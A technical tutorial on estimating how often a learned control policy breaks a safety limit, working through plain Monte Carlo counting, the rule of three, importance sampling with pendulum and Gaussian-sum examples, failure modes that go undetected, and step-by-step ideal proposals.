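# Estimating how often a learned policy breaks a safety limit: importance sampling and Monte Carlo rollouts for rare violations

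## The violation probability and the cost of estimating it by counting

Rare-event estimation deals with probabilities too small to measure by waiting for the event. Owen (2018), in *Monte Carlo*, gives the failure of an insurance company and electrical blackouts as examples. The same problem arises for autonomous machines. Anyone deciding whether to deploy a controller for a robot, car or aircraft needs to know whether it breaks a safety limit once in a hundred thousand runs or once in a billion.

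Such a machine's policy is the rule it uses to pick an action from what it observes. In many current systems the policy is a neural network. Corso, Moss and colleagues (2020) point out in *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* that networks with millions of parameters are generally too large for methods that prove safety from the network's weights. Testers therefore treat the policy as a black box, putting it into simulated situations and watching what happens.

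### A pendulum under random pushes

A small test problem can introduce all the terms. *A Deep Reinforcement Learning Approach to Rare Event Estimation* (Corso, Kim and colleagues, 2022) simulates a pendulum, one metre long and one kilogram in mass, that a motor at the pivot tries to keep upright. The policy reads the pendulum's angle and speed every 0.05 seconds, twenty times in all, and each time applies a torque of at most 2 newton-metres. A random outside torque pushes the pendulum at the same moments. This push is zero with probability 0.37, 0.25 to either side with probability 0.30 each, and 1.0 to either side with probability 0.016 each. By these figures, gravity overpowers the motor once the pendulum leans more than about 24 degrees, so a run of pushes to one side can tip the pendulum too far for the motor to bring it back. *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems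 using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals* (Delecki, Katz and Kochenderfer, 2024) reuses the problem and counts a lean of more than 45 degrees as a failure. The policy here is a short hand-written formula, but everything that follows applies equally to a learned policy.

One run of twenty steps is a rollout, and the record of its states, actions and pushes is a trajectory. The pushes are disturbances, random inputs that the tester can control in simulation. The 45-degree lean is the safety limit, and a trajectory that crosses it contains a violation. The probabilities of the pushes, together with those of the start state and any other randomness, make up the nominal distribution p, which stands for the conditions that the designers expect in operation. The violation probability μ is the chance that one rollout from p contains a violation:

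$$\mu=\mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim p}\big[\mathbf{1}\{\tau\text{ violates the limit}\}\big]$$

Here τ is a trajectory, and the bracket equals 1 if τ contains a violation and 0 otherwise. For the pendulum, Corso, Kim and their co-authors give μ = 2.53 × 10⁻⁵, or about one fall in 40,000 rollouts.

The violation probability μ depends on both the policy and the nominal distribution. Delecki and colleagues note that designers typically build the disturbance probabilities from real-world data or expert knowledge, and either can be wrong. Estimating μ more precisely does not correct such errors. For example, if strong pushes were twice as common as assumed, a sequence of twenty pushes with four strong ones would be about nine times as probable.

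A violation probability is also hard to interpret without the length of the rollout. If rollouts last ten seconds and μ = 10⁻⁶, an hour holds 360 rollouts and the expected rate is 3.6 × 10⁻⁴ violations per hour, or one in about 2,800 hours. The pendulum's rollouts last one second, so its μ corresponds to 0.09 falls per hour, or one every eleven hours. The conversion assumes that rollouts start from states typical of continuous operation. If every rollout starts with the pendulum upright and still, the simulation misses falls that begin with a wobble carried over from the previous second, so the hourly figure is too low.

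### What counting costs

The obvious way to estimate μ is to run N independent rollouts under the nominal distribution and report the fraction that violate the limit. This is plain Monte Carlo, and a short calculation gives its accuracy. Score each rollout 1 if it contains a violation and 0 if it does not. The score has mean μ. Squaring changes neither 0 nor 1, so the mean of the squared score is μ too, and the variance is μ − μ² = μ(1 − μ). Averaging N independent scores divides the variance by N. The relative error, which is the standard deviation of the estimate divided by the true value, is then

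$$\frac{\sqrt{\mu(1-\mu)/N}}{\mu}=\sqrt{\frac{1-\mu}{\mu N}}\approx\frac{1}{\sqrt{\mu N}}$$

The product μN is the expected number of violations, so precision depends on how many violations are observed and hardly at all on how many rollouts were needed to observe them. A relative error of 10% requires about 100 violations, and 1% requires 10,000. At μ = 10⁻⁹, observing 100 violations takes 10¹¹ rollouts, a figure that Owen's lectures and the pendulum paper both give. If each rollout lasts one second, that is about 3,200 years of simulated time.

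Research policies have violation rates far higher than 10⁻⁹, but estimating them by counting still uses up a rollout budget quickly. In *Policy-Level Recursive Self-Improvement for Embodied AI with a Criticality World Model*, He, Tian and colleagues (2026) train policies for a four-legged robot and for robot arms. They use the phrase "curse of rarity" for the general difficulty that a fixed budget of rollouts contains fewer failures as a policy improves. *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2026) includes a direct count of 8 failures in 100,000 rollouts of a language model. With eight failures, the relative error is about 35%, and the exact 95% interval runs from roughly 3.5 to 16 failures per 100,000, a factor of more than four.

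The pendulum's "true" rate is itself an estimate, which Corso, Kim and their co-authors obtained by counting falls in five million rollouts. At this μ, that many rollouts would produce about 127 falls, giving a relative error near 9%. A budget of 50,000 rollouts would produce 1.3 falls on average, with a 28% chance of none. A tester who saw no falls would report a rate of zero, and the usual error bar would also be zero because it is calculated with the estimate in place of the unknown μ.

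A clean record does support something, though much less than zero. The probability of seeing no violation in n rollouts is (1 − μ)ⁿ. Set this equal to 0.05 and solve:

$$\mu_{\max}=1-0.05^{1/n}\approx\frac{-\ln 0.05}{n}\approx\frac{3}{n}$$

If n rollouts produce no violations, we can conclude at 95% confidence only that μ is below about 3/n, because a higher μ would have given less than a 5% chance of seeing no violations. This bound is called the rule of three. Its exact form allows a general error level α in place of 0.05. *REIN* (2026), a paper on training language models to recognise when their answers are unreliable, applies the exact form to prompts on which none of K sampled answers is correct.

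For the pendulum, 50,000 rollouts without a violation give an upper limit of 6 × 10⁻⁵, more than twice the true rate. Showing that μ is below 10⁻⁹ in this way takes three billion rollouts without a violation. That is far fewer than the 10¹¹ needed to measure such a rate, but a policy is likely to pass only if its true rate is well below 10⁻⁹. A policy whose true rate is exactly 10⁻⁹ passes 5% of the time. One with a tenth of that rate passes 74% of the time and fails the other 26%, even though it meets the requirement comfortably.

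### Sampling from a different distribution

Since precision comes from violations, a tester can gain by making them commoner and then correcting for having done so. That is importance sampling. The tester draws rollouts from a proposal q, a distribution under which violations happen more often than under p, and multiplies each violation by the importance weight w, the ratio of the trajectory's two probabilities:

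$$\hat\mu_q=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}w(\tau_i)\,\mathbf{1}\{\tau_i\text{ violates}\},\qquad w(\tau)=\frac{p(\tau)}{q(\tau)}$$

A trajectory that q produces ten times as often as p counts for a tenth. The average over many repetitions comes out right because q cancels:

$$\sum_{\tau}q(\tau)\,\frac{p(\tau)}{q(\tau)}\,\mathbf{1}\{\tau\text{ violates}\}=\sum_{\tau}p(\tau)\,\mathbf{1}\{\tau\text{ violates}\}=\mu$$

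For the estimator to be unbiased, meaning that its average equals the true value, the proposal q only needs to give some probability to every violating trajectory that can occur under p. The proposal can give safe trajectories zero probability because they add nothing to the sum.

Computing w does not require knowing the physics. Delecki and colleagues write out the probability of a trajectory under p and under q. The factors for the simulator's dynamics and the policy's choices are the same in both, so they cancel in the ratio. This leaves one ratio per time step, the nominal probability of the push divided by its probability under the proposal. For the pendulum, w is a product of twenty such ratios, and the spread of such a product tends to grow with the number of steps.

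In a simplified example, a pendulum has two time steps. At each step it is pushed left with probability 0.1, pushed right with probability 0.1, and not pushed with probability 0.8. It falls if it is pushed the same way both times, so μ = 0.01 + 0.01 = 0.02. The proposal raises the probability of a push to 0.4 in each direction and lowers the probability of no push to 0.2.

| Pushes | Falls? | Nominal p | Proposal q | Weight p/q | Share of the estimate, q × w |
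|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left, left | yes | 0.01 | 0.16 | 0.0625 | 0.01 |
| Right, right | yes | 0.01 | 0.16 | 0.0625 | 0.01 |
| The seven other pairs | no | 0.98 | 0.68 | not needed | 0 |

About 32 rollouts in 100 now end in a fall instead of 2. If exactly 32 do, the estimate is 32 × 0.0625 / 100 = 0.02, which is the true probability. The variance of a single rollout's contribution drops from 0.0196 to 0.00085, so reaching a relative error of 10% takes about 213 rollouts instead of the 4,900 needed with plain counting.

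Now suppose the tester overlooks falls to the left and chooses a proposal that pushes right with probability 0.5 and otherwise does not push. A quarter of the rollouts fall, each with weight 0.01/0.25 = 0.04, and the estimate converges to 0.01, half the true value. The output does not reveal the mistake, since every fall has the same weight and the computed relative error after 10,000 rollouts is under 2%. The proposal gave zero probability to one failure mode, one of the distinct ways the violation can happen, so the samples contain no evidence of it.

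How good can a proposal be? In the cut-down example, put probability 0.5 on two left pushes, 0.5 on two right pushes and nothing on any other pair. Every rollout now falls with weight 0.01/0.5 = 0.02, so a single rollout returns μ exactly. The general form is

$$q^*(\tau)=\frac{\mathbf{1}\{\tau\text{ violates}\}\,p(\tau)}{\mu}$$

This is the nominal distribution restricted to violations and rescaled to sum to one. Its weight is μ for every trajectory it can produce, so the estimate has zero variance. Owen calls it "perfect, but unattainable". The denominator of q* is μ, so the tester would need to know μ already to write q* down.

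Some methods can sample from q* without using its formula, but Lipkis and Agogino (2025), in *Failure Analysis of Autonomous Systems with RL-Guided MCMC Sampling*, point out that these samples do not by themselves give μ. A list of falls, half to the left and half to the right, looks the same whether the pendulum falls once in fifty rollouts or once in fifty million. In practice, the zero-variance proposal serves as a target to approach. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026), which is about testing language models that almost never err, uses the common method of repeatedly sampling from the current proposal and shifting it towards the failures found.

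### Finding a violation and measuring a rate

Much safety testing does not aim to estimate the violation probability μ. A survey by Corso, Moss and their co-authors separates three tasks. Falsification looks for any disturbance sequence that leads to a violation. Most-likely-failure analysis looks for the violating sequence with the highest probability under the nominal distribution. Failure probability estimation computes μ, the total probability of all violating sequences.

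Adaptive stress testing is a widely used method for finding likely failures. A reinforcement-learning agent, a program that learns by trial and reward, chooses the disturbances. *Discovery and Analysis of Rare High-Impact Failure Modes Using Adversarial RL-Informed Sampling* (Lipkis and Agogino, 2023) describes a version in which the agent receives a bonus for causing a violation and a penalty at each step for choosing an improbable disturbance. In *Co-simulation-Based Safety-Assessment of Black-Box Maritime Cyber-Physical Systems* (Sitorus, Tràn and colleagues, 2026), the agent steers several other ships to cause a collision with a vessel that runs a collision-avoidance system. Such a search needs far fewer simulations than counting does, and engineers can study each collision it finds and fix the cause.

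It gives no rate, however. In the pendulum example, using the probability of the most likely fall as the fall rate would underestimate the rate by a factor of more than 10,000. Twenty steps with five options at each, including no push, allow about 95 trillion sequences. The most probable sequence has no push at any step, and its probability is 0.37²⁰, or 2.3 × 10⁻⁹. No sequence that topples the pendulum can be more probable than this, but the total probability of a fall is 2.53 × 10⁻⁵, so more than 10,000 different sequences must lead to a fall.

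When the strength of the pushes varies continuously, the comparison does not even make sense, because a single sequence then has a probability density rather than a probability, and the density changes with the unit of torque. Comparing the densities of two violations does not help either, because the one with the higher density may have few similar failures around it and the other very many. Lipkis and Agogino (2023) conclude that adaptive stress testing cannot produce valid failure probabilities, and they warn that its density values are easy to misread as a sign of exceptionally low risk.

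A search that finds no failure is even harder to interpret. Sitorus and colleagues, who take their framework from the survey, describe two grounds on which testers deem a system safe: a finite exploration found no failure, or the estimated failure probability is below an acceptable threshold. A failed search puts no numerical limit on μ, however long it ran, because the rule of three covers rollouts from the nominal distribution and a search draws its trajectories from a different one.

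A falsifier tests whether a violation can happen, but for some policies the answer is already known. A language model that samples each word from a probability distribution can produce almost any text, including harmful text, so the answer is nearly always yes. Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) argue in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* that safe deployment of autonomous agents depends on how often catastrophic events might occur, not on whether they can.

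The two aims meet at one point, because a tester can use a known violation to decide where to put the proposal. *An Introduction to Rare Event Simulation and Importance Sampling* recommends using likely failures this way, and adds that approximate knowledge of them is often enough, because random sampling around a failure picks up the contribution of its neighbours. Lipkis and Agogino do the same with a violation found by stress testing: they recentre the disturbances on it, mix in the nominal distribution, and reweight. This gives a probability for the failure mode around that violation, but it can still leave out modes that the search never reached, as happened above with the falls to the left.

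Several kinds of evidence help show how far to trust such estimates. Mathematical results establish how many rollouts a given proposal needs and what a finite number of them can guarantee. Experiments on systems whose true rate is known from counting violations over very many rollouts can show whether an estimator finds that rate. Case studies in driving and aircraft simulators test whether the methods still run at realistic scale, though the true rate is usually unknown. Experiments on language models test whether the methods carry over to policies whose trajectories are text. Only road records and physical tests can show whether the simulator and its nominal distribution match the world, and there the rule of three applies to miles instead of rollouts.

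## Theory: what determines the variance of an importance-sampling estimate

The number of rollouts an importance-sampling estimate needs depends on how likely the proposal q makes each violating trajectory. In one example that can be worked out exactly, a system receives 100 independent pushes, each from a standard normal distribution (mean 0, standard deviation 1), and violates its limit when their sum S exceeds 40. The system could be a controller that can absorb a total push of at most 40. The sum has mean 0 and standard deviation √100 = 10, so the limit lies four standard deviations above the mean and μ = Φ(−4) = 3.17 × 10⁻⁵, where Φ(−x) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below −x. This is close to the pendulum's rate. Beh, Flayac and colleagues (2026) note in *Consistency considerations for rare-event importance sampling* that virtually every applied paper on a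 new sampling scheme uses this kind of event, Gaussian noise crossing a flat boundary, as a test case.

### Scarcity and uneven coverage

Let r be the proposal's violation rate, the probability that a rollout from q contains a violation. Among violating trajectories the proposal has the distribution q_V = q/r, and the nominal distribution restricted to violations is q* = p/μ, the zero-variance proposal. The importance weight of a violating trajectory is then

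$$w=\frac{p}{q}=\frac{\mu}{r}\cdot\frac{q^*}{q_V}$$

Safe rollouts contribute nothing, so the mean square of a rollout's contribution is r times the mean of w² among violations:

$$\mathbb{E}_q\big[w^2\,\mathbf 1\{\text{violation}\}\big]=r\cdot\frac{\mu^2}{r^2}\,\mathbb{E}_{q_V}\!\left[\left(\frac{q^*}{q_V}\right)^2\right]=\frac{\mu^2}{r}\,(1+\chi^2),\qquad \chi^2=\mathbb{E}_{q_V}\!\left[\left(\frac{q^*}{q_V}-1\right)^2\right]$$

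The last step works because the ratio q*/q_V averages to 1 under q_V, so its mean square is 1 plus its variance. Subtracting the squared mean μ² and dividing by the number of rollouts N gives

$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat\mu)=\frac{\mu^2}{N}\left[\frac{1-r}{r}+\frac{\chi^2}{r}\right]$$

Yang and colleagues use the variance in this form to design proposals for language models. The term (1 − r)/r measures scarcity, the variance due to rollouts that end safely. It is the plain Monte Carlo formula with r in place of μ. The term χ²/r measures uneven coverage. It is zero if the proposal makes every violating trajectory more probable by the same factor, and it grows when the proposal raises the probability of some violations much more than others. In the two-step pendulum χ² was zero, so the scarcity term alone, 0.68/0.32 = 2.125, accounts for the 213 rollouts.

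### Shifting the pushes

Now let the proposal add a constant θ to the mean of every push. The ratio of the two normal densities for one push x is exp(−θx + θ²/2). Multiplying a hundred of these gives

$$w=\exp(-\theta S+50\,\theta^2)$$

so the weight depends on the pushes only through their sum. The mean square under q equals the mean of w itself under p, because one factor of w converts q back into p. Multiplying the nominal density of S by exp(−θS) produces another normal density, centred on −100θ and scaled up by exp(50θ²). Hence

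$$\mathbb{E}_q\big[w^2\,\mathbf 1\{S>40\}\big]=e^{100\theta^2}\,\Phi\big(-(4+10\,\theta)\big)$$

A shift of θ = 0.4 centres the sum exactly on the limit. The formula gives e¹⁶ × Φ(−8) = 8.886 × 10⁶ × 6.221 × 10⁻¹⁶ = 5.528 × 10⁻⁹. Dividing by μ² = 1.003 × 10⁻⁹ gives 5.511, and subtracting 1 leaves a squared relative error of 4.511 per rollout. A 10% relative error requires 4.511/0.01, or about 451 rollouts, whereas plain Monte Carlo needs (1 − μ)/(0.01 μ), or about 3.16 million.

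With θ = 1.0, the mean square is e¹⁰⁰ × Φ(−14) = 2.688 × 10⁴³ × 7.794 × 10⁻⁴⁵ = 0.21. The variance of a plain Monte Carlo rollout is 3.17 × 10⁻⁵, so the larger shift makes the variance about 6,600 times as large as it would be without importance sampling.

| Shift per push | Violation rate r | Scarcity (1 − r)/r | Uneven coverage χ²/r | Rollouts for 10% error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (plain) | 0.0000317 | 31,573 | 0 | 3.16 million |
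| 0.2 | 0.023 | 43.0 | 9.7 | 5,270 |
| 0.4 | 0.50 | 1.0 | 3.5 | 451 |
| 0.6 | 0.977 | 0.02 | 31.7 | 3,175 |
| 0.8 | 0.99997 | 0.00003 | 11,042 | 1.1 million |
| 1.0 | nearly 1 | 10⁻⁹ | 2.1 × 10⁸ | 21 billion |

The best shift is about 0.412, which needs only four fewer rollouts than 0.4. Larger shifts make more rollouts violate the limit, eventually almost all of them, but the estimate gets worse, so a high violation rate is no evidence of a good proposal. In operation, 89% of violations have a sum between 40 and 45, just over the limit. A shift of 1.0 centres the sum on 100, so the proposal lands between 40 and 45 only about once in 56 million rollouts. It misses these ordinary violations and samples extreme ones that hardly ever happen in operation.

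### Long horizons

The weight is a product of per-step ratios, so small mismatches compound over a long rollout. Suppose a simulator has T further disturbances that don't affect whether the limit breaks, such as noise on a sensor the policy ignores, and the proposal shifts each of them by 0.1. Their ratios are independent of the violation, so they multiply the mean square by exp(0.01 T). The factor is 2.7 for 100 steps, 22,000 for 1,000 steps and about 10⁴³ for 10,000 steps, which take a little over eight minutes at the pendulum's step of 0.05 seconds.

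The size of the mismatch matters as much as the horizon. If 100 irrelevant disturbances were added to the example above, shifting each by 0.1 would raise the number of rollouts needed from 451 to about 1,400. Shifting each by 0.4, the same shift used for the pushes that matter, would raise it to 4.9 billion.

Doubling the standard deviation of all 100 pushes works no better. The mean square for the upper side alone is about 5 × 10¹⁰, against 5.5 × 10⁻⁹ for the shift of 0.4, even though the sum exceeds 40 in 2.3% of rollouts and falls below −40 in another 2.3%. Most of the extra noise goes into patterns of pushes that cancel out in the sum, but each of the 100 ratios still adds variation to the weight.

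Delecki and colleagues say that variance generally rises roughly exponentially with dimension, but that a well-designed proposal can reduce it. The shift of 0.4 reduces it even though each weight is a product of a hundred ratios, because that product depends only on the sum and cannot exceed e⁻⁸, or about 0.00034, for a violating rollout.

### Efficiency as the event becomes rarer

Theorists usually judge a proposal by following a sequence of problems in which μ tends to zero, with a proposal for each. An estimator has bounded relative error if the mean square divided by μ² stays below some constant along the whole sequence. A fixed number of rollouts then gives the same percentage accuracy however rare the event becomes. Logarithmic efficiency is weaker, and allows that ratio to grow, but more slowly than any power of 1/μ:

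$$\liminf_{\mu\to0}\frac{\log\mathbb{E}_q[w^2\,\mathbf 1\{\text{violation}\}]}{\log\mu}\ \ge\ 2$$

The best possible value is 2, because a mean square is never smaller than the squared mean. For plain Monte Carlo, the mean square is μ, so the ratio of logarithms is 1.

If we raise the limit in the example and keep centring the sum on it, the mean square divided by μ² is approximately 1.25 times the number of standard deviations to the limit. This ratio grows without bound, and so does the relative error, but slowly enough that the estimator is logarithmically efficient. Raising the limit from 40 to 80 reduces μ to 6.2 × 10⁻¹⁶ but only doubles the number of rollouts needed for a 10% relative error, to about 930. Plain Monte Carlo would need 1.6 × 10¹⁷.

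These definitions describe behavior in a limit, but a tester has one policy with one μ. Choi and Glynn (2025), in *Logarithmic Accuracy in Importance Sampling via Large Deviations*, also point out that many applications have no such theoretical analysis, or the proposal derived from the theory is too hard to compute. Practitioners use importance sampling anyway and judge whether it worked by the sample variance.

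### A violation with two sides

The shift of 0.4 follows a general recipe from large-deviations theory, the study of how fast the probabilities of extreme averages shrink. The recipe centres the proposal on the most probable way for the rare event to happen. Glasserman and Wang (1997), in *Counterexamples in importance sampling for large deviations probabilities*, proved that this recipe can fail badly, giving estimators whose variance shrinks more slowly than a naive estimator's. In the simplest such case, the rare event can happen in two equally probable ways.

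If the limit applies in both directions, the system fails when the sum rises above 40 or drops below −40, and by symmetry the true probability of failure doubles to 6.33 × 10⁻⁵. With the same upward shift of 0.4, the sum has mean 40 and standard deviation 10. A sum below −40 is then at least eight standard deviations from the mean and has probability 6.2 × 10⁻¹⁶ per rollout. In 10,000 rollouts the tester records about 5,000 violations, all on the upper side. The estimate is about 3.17 × 10⁻⁵, half the true probability, with a reported relative error of √(4.511/10,000), or 2.1%.

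Unlike the pendulum proposal that never pushed left, this proposal gives every violation a positive probability, so the estimator is unbiased. Its average over all possible experiments is correct because about one rollout in 1.6 × 10¹⁵ falls below −40 and has an enormous weight (e²⁴, or 2.6 × 10¹⁰, at the limit). Those rollouts also dominate the true variance, adding e¹⁶/2, or 4.4 million, to the mean square. The true standard deviation of the 10,000-rollout estimate is therefore about 21, more than 300,000 times μ, while the tester calculates a standard deviation of 2.1% of the estimate.

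A tester who knows about both sides can easily fix this by sampling from a mixture over the two most probable failure points, a method that *Efficient importance sampling for Monte Carlo evaluation of exceedance probabilities* credits to Glasserman and Wang, and before them to Sadowsky and Bucklew. In the example, shifting half the rollouts up by 0.4 and half down by 0.4 brings the number needed for the two-sided event back to 451. For more complicated failure sets, *Deep Probabilistic Accelerated Evaluation* (2020) recommends dividing the set into regions, each with its own most probable point, and giving each region a component of the mixture. This requires a complete list of the regions, which a tester of a black-box policy rarely has.

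The variance can also mislead in the opposite direction, by being very large for an estimator that works well in practice. Choi and Glynn analyse a case in which the lower limit is twice as far away as the upper one. With limits at 40 and −80, for example, the lower side accounts for about one violation in 51 billion, so ignoring it does no practical harm, and 451 upward-shifted rollouts still usually give the answer to within 10% or so. Yet the true variance is about nine million times that of plain Monte Carlo, because of rollouts that nobody will ever observe. Choi and Glynn conclude that variance alone does not determine which of two estimators is better, and that the choice depends on the available budget and the accuracy required.

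### Sample size and Kullback–Leibler divergence

Chatterjee and Diaconis (2015), in *The sample size required in importance sampling*, replaced the variance with a measure that gives less influence to extreme weights. The Kullback–Leibler divergence of the proposal from the violating trajectories is the average, over violations as they occur in operation, of the logarithm of q*/q:

$$D=\mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim q^*}\!\left[\log\frac{q^*(\tau)}{q(\tau)}\right]$$

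They proved that, when log(q*/q) stays close to its average, about exp(D) rollouts are necessary and sufficient for the ratio of estimate to truth to be near 1. With many fewer, the estimate is very likely to be too low. In the one-sided example, exp(D) is 4.3 for the shift of 0.4 and 73 million for the shift of 1.0. For plain Monte Carlo it is exactly 1/μ, or about 31,600. With this many rollouts, an estimate only starts to be of the right size, and getting within 10% takes more. With limits at 40 and −80, exp(D) for the shift of 0.4 is still 4.3, because D averages a logarithm over real violations and only about one in 51 billion of them crosses the limit at −80.

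With limits at 40 and −40, the condition that log(q*/q) stays close to its average fails. It averages 0.8 for violations on the upper side and 34.6 for those on the lower side. The overall average is 17.7, which suggests a sample of 47 million, but the chance that a sample of that size contains even one violation below −40 is only about 3 in 100 million. This is consistent with the theorem of Chatterjee and Diaconis, because their error bound includes a term for the spread of the logarithm, which makes the bound too weak to guarantee anything at 47 million.

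Beh and colleagues closed this gap with an exact condition on the ratio q*/q, computed for a violation drawn as it would occur in operation. The estimate converges to the truth if and only if this ratio, divided by the sample size N, tends to zero in probability. N must therefore be large compared with the ratio at nearly every real violation. In the two-sided example, half the violations have ratios around 10¹⁵, so N must be far larger than that.

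They also studied the Gaussian proposal that minimises D, which matches the mean and covariance of the violating pushes. For the one-sided limit at 40, it makes the sum normal with mean 42.3 and standard deviation 2.2, and exp(D) is 1.5. As the limit moves outward, D tends to ½ log(2π/e), or about 0.42, so any number of rollouts that grows with the limit is eventually enough, however rare the event. The estimate still has infinite variance, because the proposal is so narrow that it gives sums far beyond the limit much less probability than they have in operation. *Importance Sampling and Necessary Sample Size* (2016) notes that, in general, the typical error may be moderate even when the mean squared error is infinite.

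The heavy tail may still slow convergence. Beh and colleagues conjecture that plain Monte Carlo may converge faster than this proposal once there are enough rollouts for plain Monte Carlo to work too. The proposal also can't be used directly in practice, because its parameters depend on the unknown violations. Cross-entropy fitting, described in the next section, estimates these parameters from samples. Beh and colleagues show that the direction of the shift matters most, because D grows without limit if the estimated direction does not approach the true one as the event becomes rarer.

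### Why most estimates come out too low

An unbiased estimator can be too low nearly every time if the rare exceptions are high enough to compensate. Importance weights that are products of many likelihood ratios behave this way. If a rollout has 1,000 independent standard normal disturbances and the sampling distribution shifts the mean of each by 0.1, the weight averages 1 over all possible rollouts, as importance weights must. But its median is e⁻⁵, or about 0.007, and only 6% of rollouts have a weight above 1.

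With the shift of 1.0 in the one-sided example, the lowest sum in 10,000 rollouts is typically about 62. So the sample usually contains no sums between 40 and 62, where practically all real violations lie, and the estimate usually comes out near 10⁻⁹, tens of thousands of times too low. The estimate reaches half of μ in fewer than one experiment in a hundred. But a single rollout with a sum of 42 would have weight e⁸, or 2,981, and would raise the estimate to 0.3, more than 9,000 times μ.

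Choi and Glynn describe the general pattern for sums of independent steps when the sample size grows exponentially with the number of steps. Below the required size, the estimator converges to the probability of a smaller event, the part of the violation set that a sample of that size can reach. A larger sample reaches more of the set, so the estimate rises towards the true probability. In their simulations, a proposal with too small a shift produced no violations for a long time, so the estimate stayed at zero. A proposal with too large a shift produced violations early, but the estimates stayed too low until the sample reached the predicted size.

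A nonnegative estimate with mean μ can exceed 10μ at most one time in ten, whatever the proposal distribution, but no comparable bound limits how often it falls below μ/10. In a safety case, the more likely error is therefore to make the policy look safer than it is.

### What the diagnostics can detect

The most common check on a weighted sample is the effective sample size, computed here from the violating rollouts:

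$$\mathrm{ESS}=\frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}$$

If k violations have equal weights, the effective sample size is k, and if one weight dwarfs the rest it is close to 1. *Bayesian Update with Importance Sampling* (2020) describes its well-known link to the χ² divergence between target and proposal. In the notation used here, N/ESS approaches (1 + χ²)/r as the sample grows. The other common check, the empirical variance, adds no information, because the relative error calculated from it is exactly

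$$\sqrt{\frac{1}{\mathrm{ESS}}-\frac{1}{N}}$$

when the sample variance has divisor N. This expression can never exceed 1. A tester whose estimate is tens of thousands of times too low therefore reports an error of at most 100%.

The checks do give a warning for the shift of 1.0. A few of the lowest sums carry nearly all the weight, so the effective sample size is only a handful out of 10,000 rollouts. A careful tester would reject that estimate, though the error bar doesn't show how wrong the estimate is.

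With limits at 40 and −40 and an upward shift of 0.4, the effective sample size gives no warning. It is about 10,000/5.511, or 1,815, the same as in the one-sided problem where the estimate is right. Chatterjee and Diaconis proposed a different statistic, the largest single weight's expected share of the total weight, with 1% as an example of a passing threshold. For the violating rollouts here, that share is about 0.1%, well below that threshold. Their own counterexample has the same structure. The proposal is uniform over many points, the target has half its mass on one of them, and the statistic looks good until the sample is large enough to hit that point.

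They also proved a more general result about the empirical variance. For any tolerance, there is a sample size by which the test will very probably have declared convergence, and this size doesn't depend on the target or proposal distribution. Since some problems need arbitrarily large samples, the test must sometimes declare convergence too early. The theorem's bound on that sample size is around 10³⁰³ for a tolerance of 0.1, so the result matters more in principle than in practice.

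A better statistic would not solve this problem. If one system fails only above 40 and another fails above 40 or below −40, the same 10,000 upward-shifted rollouts produce identical data for both, including the weights and recorded violations, unless some rollout falls below −40. The probability of that is about 6 × 10⁻¹², and even with a billion rollouts it would be only about 6 in 10 million. Any diagnostic computed from identical data must give the same result for both systems, although the estimate is correct for one and half the true value for the other. Yang and colleagues make the same point about estimating χ² from a batch of samples, where the trajectories that contribute most are the ones the proposal is least likely to produce.

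A tester can reduce the risk of missing a mode by changing the proposal, for example to a defensive mixture that draws some rollouts from the nominal distribution, but ruling out a missed mode requires knowledge from outside the sample. *Certifiable Deep Importance Sampling for Rare-Event Simulation of Black-Box Systems* (2021) assumes orthogonal monotonicity, meaning that increasing any of the inputs never turns a violation into a safe run. This holds for the one-sided limit but not for the two-sided limit. The paper shows that even under this assumption, cross-entropy fitting and splitting can underestimate the probability without any visible warning. Its own method therefore uses the assumption to learn the boundary of the violation set before choosing a proposal.

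## Theory: choosing a proposal for a policy that acts over many steps

The examples so far used one fixed proposal distribution for every push. But the chance of a violation changes from step to step as the policy acts. A pendulum that already leans left is far more likely to fall left than one standing upright. A proposal can use this if the distribution of each push depends on the current state.

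### Treating the disturbances as an adversary's actions

Reinforcement learning usually models a problem as a Markov decision process, in which an agent observes a state s and picks an action a, and the environment then moves to a new state s′ with probability P(s′ | s, a). The policy under test is normally the agent. To estimate a violation probability, testers swap the roles. In the survey by Corso, Moss and their co-authors, the agent is an adversary whose actions are disturbances to the environment, and the tested policy is part of that environment.

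In an example driving test from Corso, Kim and their co-authors, the adversary sets a pedestrian's movements and the noise in the car's sensors. The transition probabilities P cover everything else, including the car's own decisions. The adversary earns a reward when the car hits the pedestrian.

Each disturbance keeps its nominal probability, which this literature writes π(a | s), although elsewhere π usually stands for the tested policy. The proposal replaces π(a | s) with q(a | s) and leaves every P unchanged. The unknown transition probabilities therefore cancel from the weight, as in the first section, and one ratio per step remains:

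$$w(\tau)=\frac{p(\tau)}{q(\tau)}=\prod_{t=1}^{T}\frac{\pi(a_t\mid s_{t-1})}{q(a_t\mid s_{t-1})}$$

The cancellation makes the method usable on a black box, because a large simulator can produce a next state but usually can't output its probability. In the model of Delecki and colleagues, the probabilities of random sensor errors also cancel, as long as the tester doesn't change their distribution.

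### The ideal proposal, one step at a time

To sample from the zero-variance proposal step by step, let V(s) be the probability that a rollout now in state s will violate the limit before the horizon, and let Q(s, a) be the same probability once disturbance a has been applied. The ideal proposal is

$$q^*(a\mid s)=\frac{Q(s,a)\,\pi(a\mid s)}{V(s)}$$

If a push to the left would triple the chance of a violation, the ideal proposal makes that push three times as likely as it is in operation. The proposal's probabilities sum to one because V(s) is the average of Q(s, a) over the nominal disturbances.

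Corso, Lee and Kochenderfer (2020), in *Scalable Autonomous Vehicle Safety Validation through Dynamic Programming and Scene Decomposition*, prove that rollouts from this rule follow the zero-variance distribution exactly. If the disturbance fully determines the next state, Q(s, a) is just V at that next state. Multiplying over the steps then cancels every V except the first and the last:

$$\prod_{t=1}^{T}\pi(a_t\mid s_{t-1})\,\frac{V(s_t)}{V(s_{t-1})}=p(\tau)\,\frac{V(s_T)}{V(s_0)}=\frac{p(\tau)}{\mu}$$

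A violating trajectory ends with V = 1, and V at the start state is μ. So every violating trajectory has weight μ, and safe ones never occur.

The proof needs three assumptions. The state must include everything that affects the future, including the time left. The current state and the disturbance must fully determine the next state. The outcome must depend only on the final state. A tester can always satisfy this last assumption by adding a running record to the state.

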